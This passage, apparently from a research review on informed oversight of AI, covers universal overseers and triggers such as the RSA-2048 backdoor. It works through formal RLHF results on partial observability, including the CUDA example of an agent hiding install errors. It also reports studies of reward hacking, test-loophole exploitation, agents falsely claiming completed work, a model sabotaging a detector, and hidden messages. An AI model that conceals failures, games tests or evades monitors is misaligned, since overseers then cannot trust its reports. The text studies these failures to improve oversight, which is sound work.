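The argument assumes that the agent always picks the output with the higher reward. Real training doesn't guarantee this. It might produce an agent that has a harmful aim of its own and gives highly rated outputs only to further that aim. One reader suggested that further training should remove the harmful aim, since a similar agent that cared more about ratings would earn higher ones. Christiano agreed in theory but pointed out that reinforcement learning often fails to find the best agent.

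It also assumes that circumstances don't change after training. Suppose an agent behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. It would get good ratings throughout training and might do something terrible years later. A universal overseer knows what the agent knows now, but the agent may not yet "know" in any sense what it will do then. Developers would need another method, such as searching for inputs that trigger bad behaviour.

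If the overseer needs ten times as much computing power per output as the agent, rating every output would multiply the computing power needed for training by roughly eleven. Christiano proposes rating fewer than one output in ten, which works only if the agent can learn well from such sparse ratings.

### How an overseer might catch up with a trained model

Christiano's examples show why universality is hard to achieve, even for an overseer that can use any method of reasoning we trust. In most of them, training searches through many programs for one that predicts past data well, then applies it to new cases. We trust the program because it has worked, but it may contain knowledge that never appears in its predictions.

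The easiest case is a program that reasons from explicit rules, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". An overseer with the training data can check how well the rules explain that data. If the fit is good, the overseer can accept the rules as probably true and follow the program's deductions to the same conclusions.

Suppose the program simulates a room with Alice and Bob in it, atom by atom. The simulation may determine whether Alice is happy, but it contains only the positions of atoms. The overseer needs what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, a rule that translates facts about atoms into facts about people. The overseer could search for one that fits what it already knows about the room. Christiano hopes this search would not be much harder than the one that found the simulation.

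Christiano's hardest example is a program that predicts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large table of numbers and reading off one entry. The other entries act like probabilities of further events, but nothing in the program identifies those events. The overseer can easily learn that the stock market forecasts are good. To learn what other predictions the table contains, it has to guess what each row means and check whether its guess explains both the table's structure and the program's success. Christiano thinks a good enough Bayesian reasoner could do this, but he calls the discussion speculative.

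A program may also design a second program and use it with little testing. The overseer can't rely on a track record for the second program, but an overseer that knows everything the first program knows also knows why the first expected the second to work. Christiano is more optimistic about this case than about opaque programs that "just work", which large neural networks seem to resemble much more closely.

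### Whether behaviour reveals beliefs

In a comment on *Towards formalizing universality*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong objected that nobody can deduce an agent's beliefs from its outputs alone. He had earlier argued the same about preferences. If a chess program makes a losing move, it may want to win and wrongly believe the move is good, or it may want to lose and know the move is bad. To choose between these explanations, we have to assume something about how irrational the program is, so on this view we assign its beliefs rather than discover them.

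Christiano's reply to another reader answers much of this. He doesn't assume there is a fact about what a program really believes, so the overseer doesn't have to choose one reading of its beliefs. The overseer has to do at least as well as every reasonable reading, and mistaken readings are easy to beat. In the chess example, an overseer that knows the move loses has nothing to learn from either reading, so it doesn't have to work out what the program wanted.

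The reply works for the definition, but it makes the definition depend more on the word "reasonable", which Christiano left vague. It also doesn't give developers a procedure for testing an overseer. They can't list every reasonable reading of a neural network, so in practice a test will cover only a few.

### Programs that are right only where someone checks

Another objection concerns trust based on a track record. Christiano discusses an AI mathematician that reasons like Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for stating correct theorems without proof. Suppose its intuitions have been right every time we could check them, and they also support claims we can't check. The record fits equally well with its claims being generally true and with their being true only in the cases we can check.

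More checking can't separate these two hypotheses, because they predict the same result for every check. If we start by thinking the first is ten times as likely as the second, we will still think so after a million successful checks, which leaves about a 9% chance that the unchecked claims are unreliable. A scheme that relied on 20 independent programs of this kind would have only about a 15% chance that all of them were reliable. A reader raised this worry about schemes that depend on many such judgements in a row, and suggested that the chance of the second hypothesis might be close to 50%.

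Christiano asked where the 50% came from. He thinks an overseer may trust a program because it works, provided general reliability was the more likely hypothesis to begin with. He added that errors in unchecked cases are probably not catastrophic in themselves, but they become so if the program is telling the truth to gain trust that it will later exploit. In that case, something is happening inside the program that its outputs don't show, and a universal overseer would have to know about it.

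This answer makes universality harder to achieve. An overseer can't establish universality from good results alone, because a program that will misbehave when it gets the chance has the same record until then as a trustworthy one. The overseer needs other evidence, such as evidence about how the program reaches its answers. "Reading what the agent knows from its internal state" covers attempts to obtain it.

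### Plans that training has stored

Inspecting the finished agent may not be enough either. Hubinger's *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019) starts with an AI system that deceives its programmers. Its internal reasoning conflicts with what it says, so an overseer that could read the reasoning would discover the deception. Hubinger then replaces the system with a huge table that lists what it would have output in every situation. The table contains the same deceptive outputs but does no reasoning, so an overseer that looks for beliefs in its internal processing will find none and may conclude that the table is safe.

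Hubinger worries that, even in an AI system that isn't just a table, the planning could happen during training and leave only its results in the agent's weights. This could happen in distillation, where developers train one model to reproduce another's outputs. If the first model worked out which answers would mislead the overseer, the second might learn to give those answers without doing that reasoning itself.

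Christiano replied that the overseer should be universal with respect to the whole training process. The table is easy to dominate, since it does no thinking that the overseer could miss, but the dangerous knowledge lies in the process that built it, which may be very hard to dominate. Hubinger agrees that a definition can include the training process, but he expects difficulty in practice, because even tools that made every part of a finished model transparent might not be enough if the training process remained opaque.

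A researcher at ARC gives a related reason for its plan to watch training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody with realistic computing power can tell, from the finished code, which of several equivalent programs it came from. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore wants to record new structure as training adds it to the weights, and use those records to estimate how often the model would behave catastrophically.

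The plan relies on ARC's No-Coincidence Principle, the idea that any behaviour that would be very surprising by chance has a structural explanation. The researcher admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag".

Even without such tools, a developer can at least preserve evidence of how a model was trained by keeping the training data, intermediate versions of the model and the outputs of any other model it learned from. An overseer that can see only the final weights can't examine that process.

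### Rejecting what the overseer does not understand

Since universality is so hard to achieve, an overseer could instead give low ratings to everything it doesn't understand, as one of Christiano's readers proposed (see "Is it a serious worry?"). Christiano replied that this would make the agent much less useful. For example, if an AI system designed a particle accelerator using physics that nobody could follow, its owners would have to turn the design down.

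The reader hoped that the loss would be temporary, because amplification would later produce more capable overseers. Christiano doubted this, because by the time an overseer understands why one action works, agents may be proposing better actions that are even harder to understand.

Giving the overseer the agent's training data would narrow the knowledge gap, but might not close it. An agent can learn complicated patterns from millions of examples, and an overseer with the same examples may not notice them. Christiano sees this access as a reason informed oversight isn't obviously impossible, but he doesn't think it solves the problem.

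The reader then proposed a milder test, in which the overseer asks how much it would approve of the action if it had thought of the action itself. Christiano replied that people who come up with a sophisticated plan usually understand why it works, whereas an overseer that is only given the plan doesn't gain that understanding. The exceptions are people who find a plan by luck or through a very powerful search, and he considers powerful searches dangerous for the same reason as powerful agents.

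A universal overseer could approve an unfamiliar action because similar ones have worked, as long as the agent knew nothing that would change the overseer's mind. Without such an overseer, whether to reject a puzzling action depends on the stakes. Suppose an action that the overseer understands is worth 5, while a puzzling one is worth 8 if it works as it appears to and −100 if it hides a disaster. Rejecting the puzzling action is better on average if the chance of disaster is above about 2.8%.

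That chance may rise during training, because rewarding puzzling actions that seem to work also rewards any whose harm the overseer can't see. A low rate of hidden disasters at the start of training is therefore weak evidence that accepting puzzling actions will remain worthwhile. Christiano's objection is strongest for work where mistakes do little harm or are easy to reverse, because rejecting puzzling actions there gives up a lot to avoid a small loss.

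## What training produces when the overseer sees less than the agent

Nobody has built a universal overseer, so developers train agents on ratings from people and models that miss part of what the agent saw and did. Researchers call this condition partial observability. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that when RLHF under partial observability fails to produce the best agent for the user, the agent it does produce makes its work look better than it is, gives up true value to make a better impression, or does both.

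### Rewarding how good the work looks

In their model, the agent takes a series of steps, and each complete run has a true value, G. The agent sees everything that happens, but the overseer sees only some observations, such as a log file. From these the overseer forms a belief about which runs could have produced them, and uses that belief to calculate the expected value of G.

The overseer trains the agent by comparing pairs of runs. If it expects the runs to have values V₁ and V₂, it prefers the first with probability σ(β(V₁ − V₂)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability and β measures how consistent the overseer's choices are. So the overseer usually picks the run that looks better, and does so more reliably when the difference is large.

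Standard RLHF assumes that the overseer saw everything. It therefore treats these choices as comparisons of true value, although they are comparisons of appearances. Two averages describe the result for any policy (a rule for what the agent does in each situation):

- J is the average true value of the runs that the policy produces.
- J_obs is the average value that the overseer expects after seeing the observations from those runs.

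If each state always produces the same observation and the overseer makes unlimited comparisons, the policy that does best in training is the one with the highest J_obs, but the user wants the one with the highest J. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

The model also makes the generous assumptions that the overseer knows what it values, averages correctly over the possibilities and never gets tired. Lang and colleagues consider an overseer that also knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly. For that overseer, J_obs equals J even if it observes nothing, because it can calculate what the policy will achieve. They call this case unrealistic, since an overseer normally doesn't know the policy it is judging.

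### An installation error that nobody sees

Their main example is an agent that installs software. It first installs drivers for a graphics card, which adds 1 to its reward. It can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. Success adds another 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a short instruction that discards any error messages. The user dislikes hidden failures, so hiding one subtracts 1 more.

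The overseer sees only the log. After a hidden failure, the log shows that the drivers were installed and contains nothing about CUDA, just as it would if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers. Suppose the overseer thinks the two explanations are equally likely. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure −5, so the overseer values the run at the average, −2. A failure that appears in the log is worth −4. Hiding the failure therefore raises the overseer's estimate by 2, even though it lowers the run's actual value by 1.

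If the installation succeeds half the time, the agent's options compare as follows.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value (J) | How good it looks (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| tries to install CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries to install CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. Lang and colleagues confirmed this by training on choices from a simulated overseer. Training stops favouring hiding only when the overseer thinks it more than 83% likely that a log showing no errors means a hidden failure. In general, the threshold is 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding. In their simulations, the agent's behaviour switched exactly at this threshold.

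### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A run's overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse than it is, or zero. Averaging these over a policy's runs gives two definitions, both relative to some reference policy:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and also a higher J_obs.
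- A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy and also a lower J.

The policy that hides errors has an average overestimation error of 1.5, while the policy that logs them has none, so hiding is deceptive inflation. The definition requires only that the agent's behaviour leads the overseer to false beliefs and scores higher as a result, not that the agent intends anything.

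Overjustification is less familiar because it leaves the overseer better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student spending an entire weekly meeting detailing last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

It also occurs in the CUDA example. Suppose the CUDA installation works only 10% of the time, and the overseer is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, which has a true value of 1. But stopping also leaves a silent log, so the overseer values it at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with full logging has a true value of −2.5, and the overseer values it correctly. RLHF therefore produces an agent that attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the log will show that it isn't hiding anything, and the user ends up 3.5 worse off than if the agent had stopped.

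The theorem compares a policy that maximizes J_obs but not J with one that maximizes J but not J_obs. If observations are deterministic, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second.

The proof uses a policy's evaluation error, J_obs − J, which equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. The policy that training selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its evaluation error is higher. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. A higher overestimation error, combined with the higher J_obs, is deceptive inflation. A lower underestimation error, combined with the lower J, is overjustification.

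The same reasoning shows how large the evaluation error has to be. Let h be the truly best policy, w the policy that wins in training, and Δ the evaluation error of each. Because w looks at least as good as h,

J(w) + Δ(w) ≥ J(h) + Δ(h), and so Δ(w) − Δ(h) ≥ J(h) − J(w).

A worse policy can win only if its evaluation error exceeds the honest policy's by at least the true value it loses. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) state the result in this form in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* and build a penalty scheme on it, described in the section "Penalising misconduct that audits only sometimes catch". In the first CUDA example, hiding errors raises evaluation error by 1.5 and lowers true value by 0.5. In the second, the honest policy's evaluation error is −5.4 and the winner's is 0, a difference of 5.4, which exceeds the 3.5 loss in true value.

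The inequality also implies that if the evaluation errors of any two available policies differ by at most 0.5, training can leave the user at most 0.5 worse off. An overseer that underrates every policy equally does no harm, as in the Bayesian argument. But this limit holds only for the policies compared, and a more capable agent may find a policy with a much larger error.

Under the theorem, the policy that wins in training can look either better or worse than it is. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which it is better than it looks but not the best available, and others in which it is worse than it looks but still the best. They also assume that what the overseer sees depends only on the state of the environment. This excludes an agent that simply tells the overseer that its work succeeded, and such reports might make matters worse.

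### Why more suspicion is not enough

A developer might respond by telling raters to distrust silent logs. In the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, this works if the raters are suspicious enough. But if the chance of success is below one third, stopping is the best policy, and no amount of suspicion will make RLHF choose it. An attempt with hidden errors looks the same as stopping if it fails and better if it succeeds, so it always looks better on average.

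In a second example with the same difficulty, the agent has installed Python and can now install NumPy, a package for numerical work. Success is worth 5 to the user, failure is worth −1, and the two are equally likely. By default the installer logs only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as no attempt. The agent can ask for a detailed log instead, but the user finds the extra output annoying, so a success with a detailed log is worth 4.

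The best policy is to install NumPy with the default log. What RLHF selects depends on the overseer's trust:

- If the overseer is 90% sure that silence means success, skipping the installation looks worth 4.5. The agent skips it.
- If the overseer is only 10% sure, skipping looks worth 0.5, while installing with the detailed log is worth 1.5 and looks it. The agent produces the clutter.

The switch comes at 30%. Training never selects the best policy, because to the overseer a success with the default log looks the same as skipping, and a failure looks worse. Changing the overseer's trust only replaces deceptive inflation with overjustification.

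The overseer also can't always avoid this problem by choosing its comparisons cleverly. Lang and colleagues describe an agent with three actions, where training fails to select the best one whichever appearance the overseer favours. The best action normally looks the same to the overseer as the second action, but occasionally ends in the same result as the third. If the overseer favours the appearance shared by the first two, training selects the second action, which produces that appearance every time. If it favours the other appearance, training selects the third.

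### What a model of the overseer's beliefs can recover

Part of the problem is that standard RLHF interprets the overseer's comparisons incorrectly. If the developer knew exactly what the overseer believes after each set of observations, the training method could correct for this. For example, suppose an overseer gives a silent log −2 and thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely. The method could then treat −2 as an average over runs with and without a hidden failure, instead of giving both the same value.

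Lang and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons and a correct model of the overseer, the learner can narrow the true value G down to functions of the form G + G′ + c. The constant c doesn't matter, because it changes the value of every run by the same amount. G′ can be any pattern of values that meets two conditions: some assignment of rewards to states would produce it, and it averages to zero under the overseer's belief for every set of observations. They call the set of such patterns the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the learner can get everything it needs from the comparisons.

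The NumPy example has no ambiguity. The learner can infer the value of stopping after Python from comparisons between runs that the overseer can identify. Subtracting this from the value the overseer gives to a silent log leaves the value of a silent success.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors, so the overseer's choices reveal only the average value of the two cases. If the overseer thinks them equally likely, adding 100 to the value of a success with error-hiding and subtracting 100 from the value of an ordinary success would leave every comparison unchanged. An agent trained on the altered values would hide errors, and no further comparisons could correct it.

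They tested the correction on the two examples with simulated overseers.

| Example | Overseer's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF | RLHF that models the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success | 90% hidden failure | Installs with full logging | Stops (best) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 90% silent success | Skips NumPy | Installs with default log (best) |
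| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 10% silent success | Installs with detailed log | Installs with default log (best) |

Modelling the belief led to the best policy in three of the four cases, while standard RLHF did so in none. But the theory predicts ambiguity in both CUDA cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second to luck. In another constructed case, some of the reward functions consistent with all the comparisons lead to even worse policies than standard RLHF does.

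In practice, a developer would know the overseer's beliefs only roughly. A further theorem shows that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause at most proportional errors in the inferred values. The multiplier grows as the situation gets closer to being ambiguous.

A bigger obstacle is that people don't hold beliefs about every possible history of a computer system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations for the few features they care about, such as whether the installation worked. They also suggest mixing cheap ratings with expensive ones from overseers who see everything, or letting the overseer question the agent.

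### When more information leads to less deference

Giving the overseer more information can have side effects, though it seems an obvious remedy. Garber and colleagues study a game in which an AI assistant can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop the action. The assistant and the person want the same outcome, and each knows something the other doesn't.

In one version, the assistant has written code to delete some files. The person's operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, with equal probability, and the assistant can't see which. The code is equally likely to be type A or type B, and the person can't see which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0.

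| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version, the best joint plan is for the assistant to always wait and for the person to approve the code on version 2.0 and stop it otherwise. This plan gives an average payoff of 1.

If the person sees the full version number, the best plan changes. The assistant runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B. The person can then infer that any code they are asked about is type B, and stops it only on version 1.0. The average payoff rises to 1.33, compared with about 1.17 if the assistant had kept asking every time. The person knows more and gets a better result, but has a say in fewer cases.

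Garber and colleagues proved that more information never lowers the best payoff a person and an assistant can achieve together. If the person knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always wait without lowering that payoff. When the person knows only part of it, giving the person more information may make the assistant wait more often or less often, and so may letting the assistant send more messages. But if the person ignores what the assistant's waiting reveals, more information can lower the payoff.

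This game has no ratings or training, and the assistant has no reason to mislead anyone, so it isn't evidence that informing an overseer makes agents deceptive. Garber and colleagues also leave open how often such cases arise in practice. But a developer who wants people to keep the final say can't assume that informing them better will ensure this, and should measure how often the agent acts without asking.

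### Human evaluators before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on real people. The researchers trained small language models on two tasks and tested whether people could still tell right answers from wrong ones.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. The researchers used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two AI responses. In the second task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This reward imitated human evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple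 tests.

The researchers then hired 35 people to judge answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge programs. The judges had three minutes per answer or ten per program, earned more for correct judgements, and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
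|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last column includes only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the wrong outputs had become more convincing.

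The flawed reward seems to have caused this result. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for true correctness, it became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people much less often. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, since evaluators of programs spent slightly longer on outputs from after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nor was the effect limited to a few gullible people, as between 71% and 90% of evaluators got worse, depending on the task and reward.

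After RLHF, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and evaluators found their invented evidence more convincing. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote, even though the models hadn't seen those tests in training. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests but all of the evaluator's. The one written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

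This is close to deceptive inflation, with real people as the evaluators. But the evaluators had the whole passage or program in front of them and mainly lacked time, so part of the problem was how long careful evaluation takes. The experiment also doesn't show that anything in the models distinguished wrong answers from correct ones, and training can favour convincing errors without such a distinction. The models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters each, and Wen and colleagues tested only two tasks, with one time limit for each.

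### Reward hacking and false claims of finished work

More recent studies cover agents that use tools and take many steps, most of which the user never sees. One concern is reward hacking, which is earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the evaluation group METR spent three weeks testing OpenAI's o3 model before its 2025 release and found reward hacking in about 1–2% of test cases.

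*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, a 2026 study, describes how such behaviour develops in models trained to write code and rewarded for passing automated tests. The tests had three known loopholes. For example, a program could exit before a test could fail. Before the models began to cheat regularly, they first got better at judging whether their own code was correct, then at predicting whether it would pass the tests, and then at reasoning about the loopholes.

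This order matters for informed oversight because a model that can predict both whether its code is correct and whether it will pass the tests has the information it needs to find cases where the two differ. When the researchers closed some of the loopholes, the models exploited those still open. Rewarding real correctness suppressed the cheating, but the cheating quickly returned when the researchers brought back the flawed tests.

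Current models also game rewards in settings where nobody trained them to. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed frontier models in simple simulated worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. The models systematically earned high visible rewards while doing poorly on the hidden objective. Some of the behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task. Li and colleagues cite a more worrying case from a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others. A developer's production model, asked to write instructions for a reward-hacking detector, wrote a plausible set deliberately designed to miss subtle cheating.

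The other concern is agents that say they have finished work when they haven't. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 widely used agents simple reading, writing and searching tasks, then interfered with their environments, for instance by making a download fail. All 11 commonly concealed such failures instead of reporting them. According to a summary by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, the agents gave unsupported results, replaced unavailable sources with others, or made up files.

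*DecepEval* (2026) illustrates an information gap with an agent that had to revoke login credentials but couldn't reach the system it needed. The agent correctly noted that access had failed, that it didn't know whether the credentials still worked, and that its checks were incomplete. It then reported that the revocation was complete. Anyone who saw only the report would think the credentials no longer worked. The researchers had given the agent an incentive to deceive, so the test doesn't show how often agents do this unprompted.

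Agents also make false claims without any such pressure. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents with no instruction or incentive to lie, and notes that developers now track the problem. Anthropic scores false claims of completion in its reports on Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists exaggerated success among the misbehaviours found in coding work. Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on other agents' claims without checking them. In that case, the model that writes the report may have no more information than the user, and seeing more of its reasoning would show only that it hadn't checked.

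These findings fit the theory, but most don't test its causal claim. To show that partial observability in training caused an agent's false reports, researchers would have to compare similar agents trained with overseers who see different amounts. The study of coding rewards comes closest, because it varied whether the tests had loopholes. The others show that agents already behave in ways that an overseer who reads only the final report would reward.

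### Tired reviewers

An overseer may also see less over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents wears down the attention and skills it requires. People stop reading closely when they have to approve one step after another, and they get worse at judging work they rarely do themselves.

Developers often use approvals and other user behaviour to evaluate and improve their systems. An alert reviewer might question a plan that a tired one accepts because it reads well. If training treats a tired reviewer's approval the same as an alert one's, it will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make careful review less likely, so the next round of ratings is less reliable. This can happen even if the developer doesn't want reviewers to be tired.

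In the CUDA example, a tired reviewer reads less of the log and is less suspicious of what is missing. Both make the agent more likely to be rewarded for hiding errors.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that reading a search result is much easier than following an agent's plan while the agent carries it out, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that users can give low ratings to outputs that make oversight harder. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable outputs, even when these encourage them to rely on the system too much.

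Their position paper draws on research about automation and attention, but it doesn't measure the complete loop from fatigue to worse ratings to a worse agent. Fatigue also isn't necessary for the failure, since the evaluators in the 2024 experiment made more mistakes after RLHF without putting in less effort. The practical advice is still sound. Developers can watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, rotate reviewers between tasks, and avoid treating every approval as evidence of good work.

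### How the failure shows during training

The usual sign is that ratings rise while an independent check of true quality stays flat or falls, so a developer who looks only at ratings will think training is going well. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns of the same pattern in models trained to reason, whose reward can rise while their real performance gets worse.

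Suppose that approval rises from 60% to 75% over a training run while the share of correct outputs stays at 50%. The gap between approval and correctness has grown from 10 to 25 points, and all of the apparent progress is evaluation error. It also helps to track how often raters accept outputs known to be wrong, a rate that rose by 18 to 24 points in the 2024 experiment.

The independent check needs information that the raters don't have. For code, it could be a much larger set of tests. For an agent that changes a computer system, it could be the actual state of the system afterwards. Having the developers read a few outputs is a weaker check, because the same convincing errors can fool them too.

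Comparing ratings with true quality can still miss overjustification. In the CUDA example with the suspicious overseer, the agent that RLHF produces looks as good as it is, so its evaluation error is zero, but the user still loses 3.5 because a better policy was available. A developer has to find this loss by comparing the agent with earlier versions of itself, or with an agent trained by overseers who saw more, using the independent check on both. Long logs, needless tests and repeated explanations that add nothing for the user are also worth investigating.

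## Asking the agent to show its work

The most direct way to close the information gap is to ask the agent what it knows. The agent could submit a report with each output to help the overseer judge it. Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write while they work. How useful either source is depends on what training rewards, because an agent rewarded only for how good its work looks has no incentive to reveal evidence that the work is bad.

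### Rewarding informative reports

Christiano considered this idea in 2016. The agent produces an output and a report, and its reward is

B + λ·Info.

B is the overseer's rating after reading the report, Info measures how much the report helped the overseer evaluate the output, and λ is the weight given to Info. If the output is a story, Taylor and colleagues suggest that the report could list the works the story refers to or copies from.

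Suppose an agent that has to write an essay has three options.

| What the agent does | B | Info | Reward if λ = 0.25 | Reward if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an original essay | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.7 |
| Copies and conceals it | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.825 | 0.9 |
| Copies and discloses it | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.425 | 1.1 |

Concealed copying earns more than disclosed copying when 0.8 + 0.1λ is greater than 0.2 + 0.9λ, which is when λ is below 0.75. Above that, disclosed copying earns more. The original essay never earns the most, because it always earns 0.2 less than concealed copying. The honest writer's report is no more informative than the concealer's, because both writers claim to have copied nothing and the overseer can't tell which claim is true.

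So a small λ produces an agent that hides its copying, while a large λ produces one that copies in order to have something to disclose. In the second case, the overseer knows about the copying, but the user still gets an essay they didn't want.

### Separate rewards for the output and the report

The problem arises because adding the two rewards together lets the agent trade one against the other. Christiano also considered a variant that keeps them separate. Training adjusts a model's parameters along a gradient, the direction that raises the reward fastest. In this variant, the process that writes the essay follows the gradient of the rating alone, and the process that writes the report follows the gradient of informativeness alone.

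With the same numbers, this gives the right result in two steps:

1. If the essay is a copy, the report earns 0.9 for disclosing that and 0.1 for concealing it. The reporting process learns to disclose.
2. Once reports disclose copying, a copied essay gets a rating of 0.2 and an original one gets 0.6. The writing process learns to write original essays.

The first step has to come before the others because if the writing process learns to copy before the reporting process can describe copying, copies will earn 0.8 for a while and training will reinforce them.

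The variant also needs a reporting process that has information about what the writing process did but that the writing process can't influence. These requirements are hard to meet together. If one neural network does both jobs, the report can draw on everything the network computed while writing. But training for higher ratings also changes the parameters that produce the reports, which could make the reports less candid even though nobody rewards that directly. Using two separate networks would remove this problem, but the second might have no more information about the essay than the overseer has.

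### Explanations that apply to later outputs

In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, William Saunders proposed another way to stop reports from lowering the agent's rating. The overseer rates each output before reading its explanation, but in light of all the explanations it has already read. The informativeness reward covers only what is new to the overseer.

The first time the agent copies an essay and explains how, the overseer rates the essay 0.8 because it hasn't read the explanation yet. It then rates the explanation 0.9 for informativeness. The second time, the overseer recognises the copying, so it rates the essay 0.2 and gives almost no reward for an explanation it already has. Writing an original essay, which scores 0.6, is now the better choice. Each output is a separate episode in training, so the agent gains nothing by holding back an explanation to protect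 its later ratings.

This works only if explanations generalise. If the agent explains only that an essay follows an obscure book from 1931, the overseer can catch other copies of that book, but the agent can copy a different one. An explanation of how the agent finds and disguises its sources could expose a class of copies. The overseer might also learn which signs of copying to look for in a record of the agent's computation.

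Saunders lists several weaknesses. Training becomes harder, because the agent earns the full reward for each kind of explanation only once. The agent may also be able to carry out a deception before it can explain it well enough, and in the meantime nobody can tell that it is misbehaving. The scheme also does nothing about deceptions that have no generalisable explanation. The encrypted messages in cat pictures may be an example, because explaining the method doesn't expose the next message.

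Another drawback is that the scheme rewards the agent for using each new kind of copying once. The first time a new kind appears, it earns 0.8 + 0.9λ, which is more than an original essay earns at any λ. This incentive may be acceptable for essays in a training environment, but not for actions with serious consequences.

### What form a report should take

A list of sources helps an overseer detect plagiarism but not hidden messages. Taylor and colleagues ask what kind of report would let an overseer detect both, as well as a third offence nobody had thought of. A report with a fixed format covers only the faults its designers foresaw. A free-text report could describe any fault, but the overseer then has to judge whether it left something out.

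An agent's report can be something the overseer runs, rather than a description. Saunders's *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* suggests building a toy model in which an agent has to censor data so that nobody can recover a sensitive variable from it. The agent also has the goal of hiding that variable in the censored data so that only its own decoding network can find it. The natural report is a copy of that network. By running it, the overseer can see how much information the agent has hidden without having to understand the method.

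Saunders lets the agent choose how honest to be by having it set how much random noise to add to the copy before handing it over. He expects the agent to look for encodings that it can read but the overseer can't. The example suggests that the overseer should ask for tools and evidence it can test, where they exist, instead of assurances. It doesn't show how the overseer would know to ask for a decoder.

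### Confessions

In 2025 Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to give confessions. After a model answers a request, it is asked to report how well the answer complied with its instructions. Another model judges the confession and rewards it only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps the reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in.

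The first part of the confession lists the objectives a good answer should have met and assesses whether the model's answer met each one. The second part covers uncertainties, conflicts and judgement calls. The confession is broader than a list of copied works, but the model still has to recognise that something belongs in it.

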